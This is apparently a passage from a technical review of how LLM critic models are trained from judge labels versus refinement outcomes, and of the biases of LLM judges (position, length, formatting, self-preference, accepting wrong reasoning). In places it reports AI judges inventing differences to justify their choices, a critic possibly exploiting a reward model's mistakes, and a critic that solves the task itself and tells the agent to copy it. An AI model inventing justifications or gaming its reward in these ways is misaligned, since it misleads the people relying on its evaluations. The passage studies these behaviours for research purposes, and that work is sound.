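Suppose that in the tank problem, every refinement made with critique A, which identifies the real error, or D, which states the answer, reaches 48 litres, while every refinement made with B, which attributes the error to the loss, or C, which says the solution is correct, repeats 50. If the judge prefers 48 to 50 and calls two answers of 50 a tie, the utilities are 1.0 for A and D and 0.5 for B and C. Then $\log Z$ is about 9.31, and the target log-ratios are 10 − 9.31 = 0.69 and 5 − 9.31 = −4.31. Training aims to make A and D about twice as probable as before, and B and C about one seventy-fifth as probable. The size of the utility difference affects these targets, whereas DPO uses only which critique in a pair is preferred. But A and D get the same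 utility, even though D only states the answer.

As a control, Yu and colleagues trained the same critics on judge labels, a method they call DPCO. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the first critique with the second and the third with the fourth, and each critic learned from those choices by DPO. Five actors, the original four and Llama-3-70B, then answered questions from ten benchmarks and revised their answers using each critic's critiques. For questions and mathematics, the judge compared the final answers with reference answers. For code, a program ran tests. The final scores therefore measure correctness, even for critics trained on the judge's preferences.

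Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers with the untrained critic, then after DPCO, then after RCO. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is the plain average over all ten benchmarks.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | Ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 19.7 / 20.5 / 24.2 | 48.9 / 55.3 / 64.3 | 39.7 / 42.4 / 46.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 18.1 / 16.0 / 23.6 | 44.9 / 57.2 / 65.5 | 39.5 / 41.7 / 46.2 |
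| Llama-3-8B | 25.4 / 21.9 / 32.3 | 58.1 / 60.8 / 71.0 | 43.6 / 43.3 / 50.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 16.3 / 20.0 / 26.5 | 41.9 / 54.7 / 63.9 | 36.5 / 41.7 / 45.5 |
| UltraCM-13B | 20.9 / 22.4 / 25.2 | 56.3 / 58.9 / 63.5 | 41.7 / 43.3 / 46.2 |

RCO, which trains critics on judgments of the refinements, beat DPCO, which trains them on judgments of the critiques, in all 50 combinations of critic and benchmark. DPCO still improved on the untrained critic in 43 of the 50, and five of the seven exceptions came from Llama-3-8B. Averaged over all the critics, DPCO raised accuracy by 2.3 points, about a third of RCO's 6.7-point gain.

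DPCO looks worse when compared with using no critic at all. Actors that revised their answers without a critique averaged 41.6%, only 0.8 points below the average with DPCO critics. For the strongest actor, Llama-3-70B, DPCO critiques appear to have been worse than no critique. When GPT-4 compared this actor's revised answers with its first answers, revision without a critique received a utility of 87.5 out of 100, compared with 80.4 to 84.8 for revision with the five DPCO critics and 89.1 to 93.6 with RCO critics.

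### Why the preferred critiques didn't help more

Preferences for critiques and for refinements diverged in Yu and colleagues' human evaluation, which offers a partial explanation. The DPCO version of Llama-3-8B trailed its rival by 8.5 points on critiques and 20.5 on refinements. The 95% interval for the critique gap runs from about −3 to 20, so the three doctoral students who compared the critiques may have had no real preference. The interval for the refinement gap runs from 9 to 32.

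The untrained Llama-3-8B critic trailed RCO by 31 points on critiques and by 22.5 on refinements. Training on judge labels thus closed most of the gap in how much people liked the critiques, and almost none of the gap in what the critiques achieved. The split was wide where answers can be checked:

| Task (40 solutions each) | RCO's lead over DPCO on critiques | RCO's lead on refinements |
|---|---|---|
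| Mathematics | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| Code | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| Questions | −7.5 | 10.0 |
| Summaries | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Dialogue | −17.5 | −7.5 |

People also found critiques harder to judge than refinements. Pairs of students agreed on 58.5% to 63% of critique comparisons and 73.5% to 79.5% of refinement comparisons. Critiques may also be harder for a judge model to compare, in which case Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could give better labels simply because comparing two answers is easier.

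The students explained their preferences by describing DPCO critiques as richer and more thorough, but with vaguer suggestions. In one case, the DPCO critic suggested adding citations to academic studies, and the actor then invented material. In another, it criticised the news article instead of the summary. Its critique of a mathematics solution missed the main mistake and asked for wrong or unnecessary changes. All these refinements came from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a weak actor that may have made poor use of a long analysis, but the results with Llama-3-70B suggest that a stronger actor wouldn't have solved the problem.

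A judge's preference for a critique can still predict how useful the critique will be. In *The Critique of Critique*, critiques that GPT-4 favoured after checking them statement by statement led to clearly better refinements than the ones it rejected, but nobody trained a critic on those choices. Checking each statement takes more work than the single comparison in DPCO, and it may make the judge less likely to reward a critique just for being thorough.

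### What else differed between RCO and DPCO

RCO needs many more judgements per solution, so its advantage might come from the extra judging. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving DPCO five times as many prompts, which left 56,535 pairs per critic after they removed invalid and inconsistent judgements. They count 40 judgements per solution for RCO and eight for DPCO, which would make the totals equal. But judging two pairs in both orders would take only four judgements, so DPCO may have received half as many in total as RCO. They also matched the number of optimisation steps by making five passes through the data for RCO and one for DPCO.

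A further test gives better evidence against the objection. Yu and colleagues retrained two of the critics with fewer critiques and refinements, down to two critiques per solution and one refinement for each, which cut the judgements per solution from 40 to four. The critics got slightly worse as these numbers fell, but they still clearly outperformed DPCO at every setting, so more judging can't account for most of the difference.

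The loss function might explain part of RCO's lead. DPCO used DPO, while RCO used a squared error that sets a target for each critique separately. DPO constrains only the gap between two texts, so both can become less probable during training (see the first section). This could be why DPCO made Llama-3-8B worse on MATH. Yu and colleagues don't report training with DPO on pairs ranked by utility, which would have changed only the labels. In ReflectEvo, which used the same loss for both kinds of pairs, the largest gap was 3.4 points. That is consistent with the loss contributing to RCO's lead, although the models and data were different too.

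RCO also had an advantage because four of the five actors used to test it had been used in its training. Its utilities reflect what those models can use, and DPCO's judge did not have this information. The results with Llama-3-70B, the fifth actor, suggest that the benefit carries over to a model outside the training data, though all five actors belong to the same family.

The most important qualification is that RCO also uses judge labels. Its reward is a judge's preference between two answers, so a judge that prefers a polished wrong answer would reward the critique that led to it. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a judge should compare. A developer with no reference answers can still use RCO, but must generate the refinements.

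*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* separates these factors more cleanly. It trains critics with three different rewards but keeps the loss constant, which the comparison between RCO and DPCO did not. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several critiques of one draft and makes those with above-average scores more probable. It rescales the scores within each group, so a reward with a wider range has no built-in advantage. The first reward is a judge's average rating of the critique on six qualities, such as whether it is specific, faithful and actionable. The second is a judge's verdict, made without seeing the critique, on whether the revision improved the draft. The third is the joint score for critique and revision described in an earlier section. All three rewards come from a judge and the tasks are writing tasks, so the paper can't compare judge labels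 with checked answers.

### Filtering a judge's pairs by their revisions

A developer can also keep the judge's labels and use refinements to remove the bad ones. In MultiCritique, Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 (a late 2023 version) label pairs of critiques, then kept only the pairs whose chosen critique led to better revisions on average. To test this filter, they trained one critic with it and one without. Both critics started from the same copy of InternLM2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate good critiques.

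| CRITICEVAL measure | Before preference training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rating of the critiques (1–10) | 5.71 | 6.07 | 4.84 |
| Correlation of the critic's scores with human scores (× 100) | 58.15 | 63.28 | 63.05 |
| Revised mathematics and code answers that pass (%) | 19.33 | 19.26 | 18.79 |
| GPT-4's rating of other revisions (1–10) | 5.78 | 6.33 | 5.99 |

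Without the filter, training on GPT-4's labels lowered GPT-4's own rating of the critic's critiques by almost a full point. This may be because the labels and ratings were produced differently. When GPT-4 labelled pairs, it counted faults in what each critique said and didn't penalise omissions, but when it rated the trained critics, it could detect omissions by comparing their critiques with human-written ones. A critic that learned to make only a few safe remarks would therefore do well in the labelling and badly in the rating. Lan and colleagues don't report checking this, and attribute the drop to noisy labels.

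The other measures changed much less. The correlation with human scores hardly depended on the filter, and revisions outside mathematics and code were still better than before training. In mathematics and code, neither critic improved the revised answers. The filtered critic's critiques got higher ratings on three of the four kinds of mathematics and code task, rising from 4.64 to 5.70 on mathematics solved in words. But the share of passing answers went from 19.33% to 19.26%. Lan and colleagues attribute this to instability in how revisions are evaluated. The human evaluation of RCO suggests another possibility, that critiques can become better liked without becoming more useful.

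The ablation is good evidence that a developer shouldn't train on GPT-4's raw labels from this procedure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their accuracy. Filtering changed both the number and quality of pairs. The critic also learned to score well with a reward model trained on those pairs, so it could have exploited that model's mistakes. Outside mathematics, the filter itself relied on a model's preferences. No run trained a critic on revision scores alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much GPT-4's labels contributed beyond the filter.

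### Critics rewarded by checked answers

For tasks with reference answers, a developer can leave out the judge. *RefCritic* tried this on competition mathematics, first training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to imitate about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts, written by a 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the actor's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many of the correct verdicts came from superficial reasoning, and the critic's suggestions tended to be vague.

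The critic then learned by GRPO from two rewards. It earned one point for a correct verdict on the solution. When it correctly judged a solution wrong, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of eight refinements that reached the right answer. The table shows the actor's accuracy after one round of criticism and revision.

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
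| None | 14.5% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Imitation, then verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Imitation, then verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Rewarding verdicts, which doesn't require any refinements, produced at least three quarters of the improvement over imitation. One reason is that the actor revised its answer only when the critic called it wrong. A critic with better verdicts therefore leaves more right answers unchanged and gives more wrong ones a second try, even if its advice is no better. Adding the refinement reward added another 1.3 to 2.1 points. With a stronger base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, adding it after the first stage raised one score by 1.2 points and lowered the other two slightly. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of this size are uncertain even though the researchers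 averaged over many sampled solutions.

In Critique-RL, Xi and colleagues started from outcome rewards and reached a similar conclusion. Critics that they rewarded only for the actor's answers became either too cautious or too eager to change things. The critic became too eager, for example, when they gave it 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. They therefore trained the critic in two stages. They first taught it to give correct verdicts, then rewarded it for correct refinements while keeping a smaller reward for verdicts and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model.

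On MATH, with Qwen2.5-3B as both actor and critic, accuracy was 36.9% without a critic and 44.2% with one trained by imitation. Retroformer and CTRL, two earlier methods that reward only outcomes, reached 44.5% and 46.1%. Critique-RL, which trains the critic in two stages, reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second. Its critic's verdicts were correct 82.8% of the time, up from 66.5% with imitation. Rewarding outcomes can therefore add very little to imitation if the critic doesn't also learn when an answer needs changing.

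When a program marks the first answers as right or wrong, as in ReflectEvo, the critic doesn't have to judge them. With the program's marks, Critique-RL reached 53.3% on MATH and the imitation-trained critic reached 48.4%. Because the program supplied the verdicts, the 4.9-point gap must come from better advice. Xi and colleagues report the best results from each stage of training, which may slightly inflate the figures.

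Neither *RefCritic* nor Critique-RL trains a critic on a judge's choices between critiques, so neither tests whether judge labels on the same critiques would have done worse. They show that reference answers are enough to train a useful critic, and that outcome rewards work best when combined with rewards for correct verdicts. Their main baselines learn by imitation, which may be weaker competition than preference training would have been.

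Newer work extends outcome rewards from single answers to agents, which take many steps to complete a task. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), the critic comments partway through a task, and an agent whose parameters don't change continues from that point several times. The critique's reward is the average of the final results. Training discards the critiques sampled at one point if they all earn the same reward, because they can't be ranked. The paper warns that on short tasks without tools, the critic's best strategy may be to solve the task itself and tell the agent to copy the solution. Critique D does this with the tank problem.

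*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains the critic and the agent together so that the critic keeps up with the agent's changing mistakes. It compares revising with a critique against trying again without one, using the same amount of generated text for both, which separates the effect of the critiques from that of a second attempt. Critiques brought larger gains on both datasets and at every phase of training, and their relative advantage was greater late in training. ReflectEvo's critics struggled in the same kind of comparison. Like the other outcome-based experiments, this one has no critic trained on judge labels.

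## Which biases of judges distort choices between critiques?

In the RCO experiment, people found the judge-trained critic's critiques thorough but vague. A judge that favours long or polished texts would train a critic to write such critiques. This preference is hard to distinguish from good judgement in ordinary pairs, because the longer or more polished text is often better. Researchers therefore build pairs that differ in only one feature and record which text the judge picks.

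Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges this way between April and June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. Most of the pairs contained two equally good answers to the same question, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is

$$b=P(\text{judge picks the text with the feature})-P(\text{judge picks the other text})$$

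If a judge picks the longer text in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter one in 10 and calls the other 10 ties, its length bias is +0.40. The questions covered mathematics, coding, facts, instructions and creative writing. None of the texts were critiques, so applying the results to critiques is an inference.

### Position bias

To measure position bias, Soumik showed each judge the same answer twice and allowed a tie. No judge favoured either position by more than 0.04. But this is an easy test, because the judge only has to detect that the two texts are identical.

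The order of the answers mattered more when the answers differed. Soumik had each judge compare 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. This raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the judge. Order can decide many pairs even when a judge has no overall preference for the first text, because the judge may favor whichever text comes first in some pairs and whichever comes second in others.

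KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, provides enough detail to separate the two effects. KC took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged them by cutting or shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names or repeating sentences. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a compressed version, then chose between the original and the damaged text in both orders. In English its net position bias was only 0.07, yet just 63% of its verdicts survived the swap. If the judge never called a tie, KC's published rates imply these counts for each 100 pairs:

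| Language | Better text both times | First text both times | Second text both times | Worse text both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63 | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| Hindi | 67 | 21 | 12 | 0 |
| Arabic | 59 | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| Swahili | 40 | 22 | 30 | 8 |

In English, the order of presentation decided the choice in 37 pairs, but the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Showing each pair only once would have made 18.5% of the labels wrong. Randomising the order would stop the errors from consistently favouring one source of texts, but they would remain as noise. Asking in both orders and dropping the disagreements would have left 63 pairs, all correctly labelled. With only ten source texts, though, the true error rate for such pairs could still be several per cent.

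Reversing the order of the critiques can't remove mistakes that a judge makes in both orders. In Swahili, 8 of the 48 labels left after reversal, or 17%, would have been wrong. Reversal therefore works best with a judge that is usually right but easily affected by order on close pairs.

There is some evidence that order also affects choices between critiques. Yu and colleagues had to discard inconsistent judgements when they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare critiques. In the tank problem, a judge that checks the arithmetic should prefer critique A, which names the real error, whether it comes first or second. Order is more likely to affect the choice between two critiques that both blame the second 20%. GPT-4o probably faced many such choices in ReflectEvo.

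### Length bias

Soumik used two sets of pairs to separate length from completeness. In the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. A judge that prefers the longer version is mostly rewarding filler. In the second set, a program cut 25 full answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length. Here the longer version contains more of the answer, so a good judge should prefer it.

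The table shows length bias on the first set under three prompts, and how often each judge chose the complete answer in the second set under the plain prompt. The combined prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and the judge answers it for both orders of the pair.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | Combined prompt | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
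| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favoured shorter ones. All five usually recognised a more complete answer, so the Llama and Gemini models rewarded completeness as well as padding.

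The standard error of a score from 50 pairs can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's preference for brevity may be due to chance. The longer text also wasn't always the padded one. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original.

Asking for more careful judgement didn't reduce the bias of most judges. Step-by-step reasoning raised every judge's bias score except Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which stayed the same. The combined prompt lowered only Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. That prompt's five criteria include completeness, which might encourage a judge to credit extra words, but step-by-step reasoning alone had a similar effect.

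Telling the judge to ignore length also does little. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) tested four judges with downloadable weights on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions from the SciArena collection, showing every pair in both orders. Adding a sentence that warned against length bias left at least 97% of the decisions unchanged. The three general-purpose judges favoured longer answers. The fourth, Skywork-Critic-70B, is specially trained to evaluate texts and had a negligible preference for length. Such training may help more than an instruction, although the study can't isolate training as the cause.

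People sometimes prefer longer answers too. The researchers who voted on SciArena had no reliable preference for length. But on 169 pairs from a second collection, ResearchQA, people were 21.4 points more likely to choose the longer answer when the length difference was one standard deviation larger. For the three general-purpose judges, the increase was only 5.9 to 11.2 points. These are correlations that control for citations and for how much unique content each answer contained. It is better to judge a longer critique by whether the extra words contain true objections or usable advice.

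Some evidence of length bias comes directly from critiques. In *MM-CRITIC*, GPT-4.1 tended to give longer critiques higher scores, but that result doesn't separate the effect of filler from that of additional correct points. A developer could easily adapt Soumik's design to separate these effects by padding a critique to three paragraphs without adding a claim, then asking the judge to compare it with the original. A second test could delete one objection from a critique that correctly identifies two errors.

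In the tank pair, length bias would help critique B. If Llama never called a tie, its score of +0.44 would mean that it chose the longer text in 72% of equal pairs. That figure doesn't predict how often Llama would choose B, because B's main claim is false, but it suggests that B could gain votes for its length whenever the judge fails to check the arithmetic.

### Polished and confident style

The largest bias in Soumik's tests was towards formatted text. Each pair had the same content, once in plain prose and once with headings, lists and bold type. Averaged over both orders of presentation, the bias towards the formatted version was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

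A formatted answer may be easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also chose between the two versions in 30 pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude and 53% for GPT-4o. The panel was only two people, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs. Still, they showed no clear preference, while the Gemini models almost always chose the formatted version.

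The effect was especially strong in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the formatted version in all 20 comparisons (ten questions, each in both orders). On creative writing, their scores fell to +0.25 and 0. Judges may have learned that good technical answers usually have lists and headings. Formatting would be a reasonable clue to quality when nothing better is available, but not when the content is identical.

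*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) reports a related test of how far judges rely on the answer alone. Judges scored answers to questions about images, then scored them again with both the question and the image removed. The fall in score, as a share of the largest possible fall, was 0.99 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 0.20 for GPT-5.1. At that rate, an answer that had scored 9 out of 10 would still get about 7.4 with nothing to check it against. GPT-5.1's scores fell as far as they could when an unrelated question replaced the original, so it penalized a contradiction much more than missing evidence.

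This difference could matter for critiques, because a judge may notice when a critique discusses the wrong problem yet approve one, like Critique B, that makes a fluent, relevant but unsupported claim. The bias that Soumik measured would favor Critique B's tidy paragraphs, and its assured tone might also help. But the effect of tone is an inference, because Soumik compared only formatting and none of these experiments varies confidence while keeping the content fixed.

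Step-by-step reasoning reduced the formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined prompt was less effective, and Claude's score rose to 0.73. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before judging. For critiques, a program could strip the headings, bullets and bold type from both texts. This wouldn't change any claim, but it also wouldn't remove fluent phrasing or a confident tone.

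### Self-preference

A judge that picks its own critiques more often may be biased, or may have written better ones. To tell these apart, a researcher needs an estimate of the critiques' quality that doesn't come from that judge alone.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used this control in an experiment with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7. Because the wording of the elements was fixed, no judge could recognise its own prose style. The selections still differed enough that a simple program could identify which model had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

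When the judges did not know who had made each selection, seven of the ten rated their own higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues estimated self-preference with the model

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_S\,\text{self}+u_{\text{judge}}+u_{\text{author}}+u_{\text{selection}}$$

"Self" is 1 when a judge rates its own selection and 0 otherwise. The term $u_{\text{judge}}$ accounts for lenient and harsh judges, $u_{\text{author}}$ for models that make better selections, and $u_{\text{selection}}$ for differences between individual selections. $\beta_S$ is how much higher a judge rates its own selections after accounting for these differences.

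Suppose a judge scores its own texts 6 and other models' texts 5. If the other judges also score its texts one point higher, the gap reflects quality and $\beta_S$ is about 0. If the other judges score both groups equally, $\beta_S$ is about 1.

Across eight of the judges, $\beta_S$ was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Chae and colleagues had excluded two judges that gave nearly all selections one of two adjacent scores. With these included, the estimate was 0.18, but the average effect was again not significant in a model that let the effect differ by judge. The effect varied considerably between judges, so a particular judge could still favour or mark down its own work.

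Removing prose style makes this a clean test but limits what it can show about critiques, because critiques have style and a judge might prefer phrasing that resembles its own. The control also counts anything that all the judges like as quality, so if every judge favours the same polished style, $u_{\text{author}}$ includes that shared bias.

Naming the author had a clearer effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled them, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Labelling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on average, and the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised the scores of selections labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly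 lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's.

The effect also appeared with research proposals, where the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Chae and colleagues didn't test critiques or tasks with a known answer.

The simplest precaution against self-preference is to hide who wrote each critique. ReflectEvo did this with neutral labels, and one model had written both reflections, so self-preference was unlikely to affect the choice between them. The risk is greater in MultiCritique, where GPT-4 judged some of its own critiques. In the tank pair, self-preference could affect the choice if the judge's model had written B and another model had written A, or if the prompt identified B as the judge's work.

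To test whether a judge favours its own critiques, one could pair them with another model's critiques of equal measured utility. An unbiased judge should choose its own about half the time. Estimating utility precisely would require many refinements per critique. If the estimates are rough, a stronger model's critiques will tend to be better than a weaker model's critiques with the same measured utility, so a stronger judge could fairly prefer its own and still appear biased. Having a judge from another model family label the same pairs would help detect this error.

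### Accepting plausible but wrong reasoning

Length and style do the most harm when a judge fails to notice that a text is wrong. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured this failure on solutions. It gave 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters the reference answer and had them mark solutions in mathematics, science and general reasoning as correct or incorrect. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time. In about 60 to 65% of their errors, the three best judges accepted a wrong solution.

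That share differs from the rate at which the judges accept wrong solutions. If Phi-4's errors divide in the same way, it accepts a wrong solution in about 6.5 of every 100 verdicts and rejects a right one in about 4. If 25 of the 100 solutions were wrong, Phi-4 would accept 26% of the wrong solutions and reject 5% of the right ones, even though almost 90% of its verdicts would be correct.

Longer reasoning sometimes made judges less accurate. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B was 96.0% accurate when limited to a 10-token verdict, but 85.5% accurate when allowed up to 8,192 tokens. The additional errors were concentrated in solutions with partly sound steps and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the steps instead of checking the answer independently. But reasoning helped on other tasks, and raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions about what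 a pronoun refers to from 71.4% to 94.6%.

Prompt wording can also make a weak judge too accepting. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when it was told to be lenient and give partial credit, because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The same instruction changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.1 points. An instruction to give a critique credit for being a reasonable attempt could similarly affect some judges, although Laddha and colleagues tested only judgments of solutions.

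There is less evidence about critiques, but it suggests the same bias. GPT-4o mini may have done so badly at telling sound critiques from unsound ones because it approved nearly all critiques. Checking a critique may also be harder than the task in *SLMJURY*, because a judge can't do it just by comparing two final answers. A judge that accepts critique B's account of the loss without recalculating has the same weakness as one that accepts a wrong solution.

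### Subtle falsehoods and invented reasons

An early test shows how easily judges can miss a small false statement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), a person inserted false information into Korean-language answers that people had rated highly. Three reviewers checked each change, and the researchers kept only the 54 answers in which all three recognised the falsehood. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then evaluated each answer on its own.

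| Size of the false change | Answers | GPT-4o noticed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| A sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| A paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 9 |

Both judges did better when they compared each false answer with the original. GPT-4o chose the original in 36 of the 54 pairs and Claude in 37, while guessing would give 27. GPT-4o identified the real error in 26 pairs and Claude in 32, so GPT-4o made at least ten of its correct choices without identifying the error. GPT-4o invented a difference between the answers to justify its choice in 13 pairs, and Claude did so in 16.

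These 2024 models are old, and the test depended partly on knowledge of Korean culture. But newer judges also report problems that don't exist. Pisupati and colleagues found such problems in 13% to 41% of the critiques they checked, depending on the judge. Their study doesn't show how often judges invent reasons when they compare critiques written by others.

In a newer test of small false details, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in a ResearchQA pair without changing the answer itself. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles reduced the four judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Random wrong years in the past reduced it more than years in the future, which are plainly impossible. Attaching web addresses to the wrong titles reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges couldn't open the sources and may have reacted to how the references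 looked without recognizing that they were false.

A critique can contain equally small errors. Suppose critique A said that the second 20% applies to the 45 litres that remain. It would still name the right step, but an actor that followed it would add 9 litres and answer 54. A judge that scored this critique alone might miss the wrong number, while one that also saw the original A could compare the two. In most preference pairs, the critiques differ in many ways, so a single false number stands out less.

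A judge can choose the better critique for a false reason. For example, it might correctly prefer critique A, but do so because it wrongly finds an extra mistake in critique B. The same kind of error could count against the better critique in another pair and make the label wrong. Verdicts without explanations, like those in ReflectEvo, hide such cases. Asking the judge to explain its choice reveals some of them, but a person or another model still has to check the explanation.

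### What the remedies gained and cost

Soumik tested the main remedies on two collections with human labels. MT-Bench contains natural chatbot comparisons. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, but the other has superficially attractive features, like critique B. Each cell below gives the percentage agreement with the human labels, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Five criteria | Reasoning first | Combined |
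|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

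On MT-Bench, the combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 and Llama's by 4.5. After correction for 20 comparisons, only Claude's and Gemini's gains from the combined method and Claude's gain from reasoning alone remained statistically significant. On LLMBar, the combined method lowered Llama's agreement by 13 points. Reasoning first was the safest choice because it did not lower any judge's agreement on either collection.

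Judging each pair in both orders lowered results on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and much of that loss comes from how ties are scored. Every disagreement between the two orders counts as a tie, and a tie is always wrong on LLMBar because one answer in each pair is clearly better. On MT-Bench, people had called a tie in 24% of the pairs, so extra ties could match their labels. A developer who builds preference pairs can drop ties, so a disagreement uses two judge calls and loses a training pair but doesn't add a wrong label.

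Soumik puts the cost of the combined method at about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those rates, labelling ReflectEvo's 121,613 judge pairs would cost about $120 with Gemini or $1,800 with Claude, although longer texts would cost more.

A remedy for one bias can strengthen another. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude less partial to formatting, but moved its length score from −0.12 to +0.06 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26. Critique B is tidier and longer than A, so the first change would make a judge less likely to choose it and the second more likely. A developer would have to test the chosen prompt on critiques that differ in one feature at a time, because agreement on chatbot answers doesn't show which effect would be larger.

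## What do wrong or biased labels teach the critic?

Random labelling errors weaken the preference a critic learns but don't reverse it. When errors share a cause, such as a judge's preference for long texts, the critic learns the same bias. A short calculation shows why, and experiments with DPO mostly agree with it, although most of them trained models to write chat answers rather than critiques.

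### Random errors

Suppose an accurate labeller would choose critique A over critique B with probability $p$, and each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the critiques contain. A becomes the chosen critique if the labeller picked it and the label stayed, or if the labeller picked B and the label flipped:

$$\tilde p=p(1-e)+(1-p)e=e+(1-2e)p$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.2, $\tilde p$ is 0.74. In its ideal solution, DPO sets the gap between the two critiques' scores equal to the log-odds of the label. These fall from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, so the critic learns to prefer A about half as strongly. It still prefers A, because

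$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

and the two sides have the same sign as $p-\tfrac12$ whenever $e$ is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the critic would learn to prefer B.

Random errors therefore mainly increase the number of labels needed. With 20% of labels flipped, the distance from one half shrinks to 60% of its original size, and detecting it with the same certainty takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. With 40% flipped, it takes 25 times as many. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives a similar result for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate $e$, where flips multiply the error bound by a factor of order $1/(1-2e)$.

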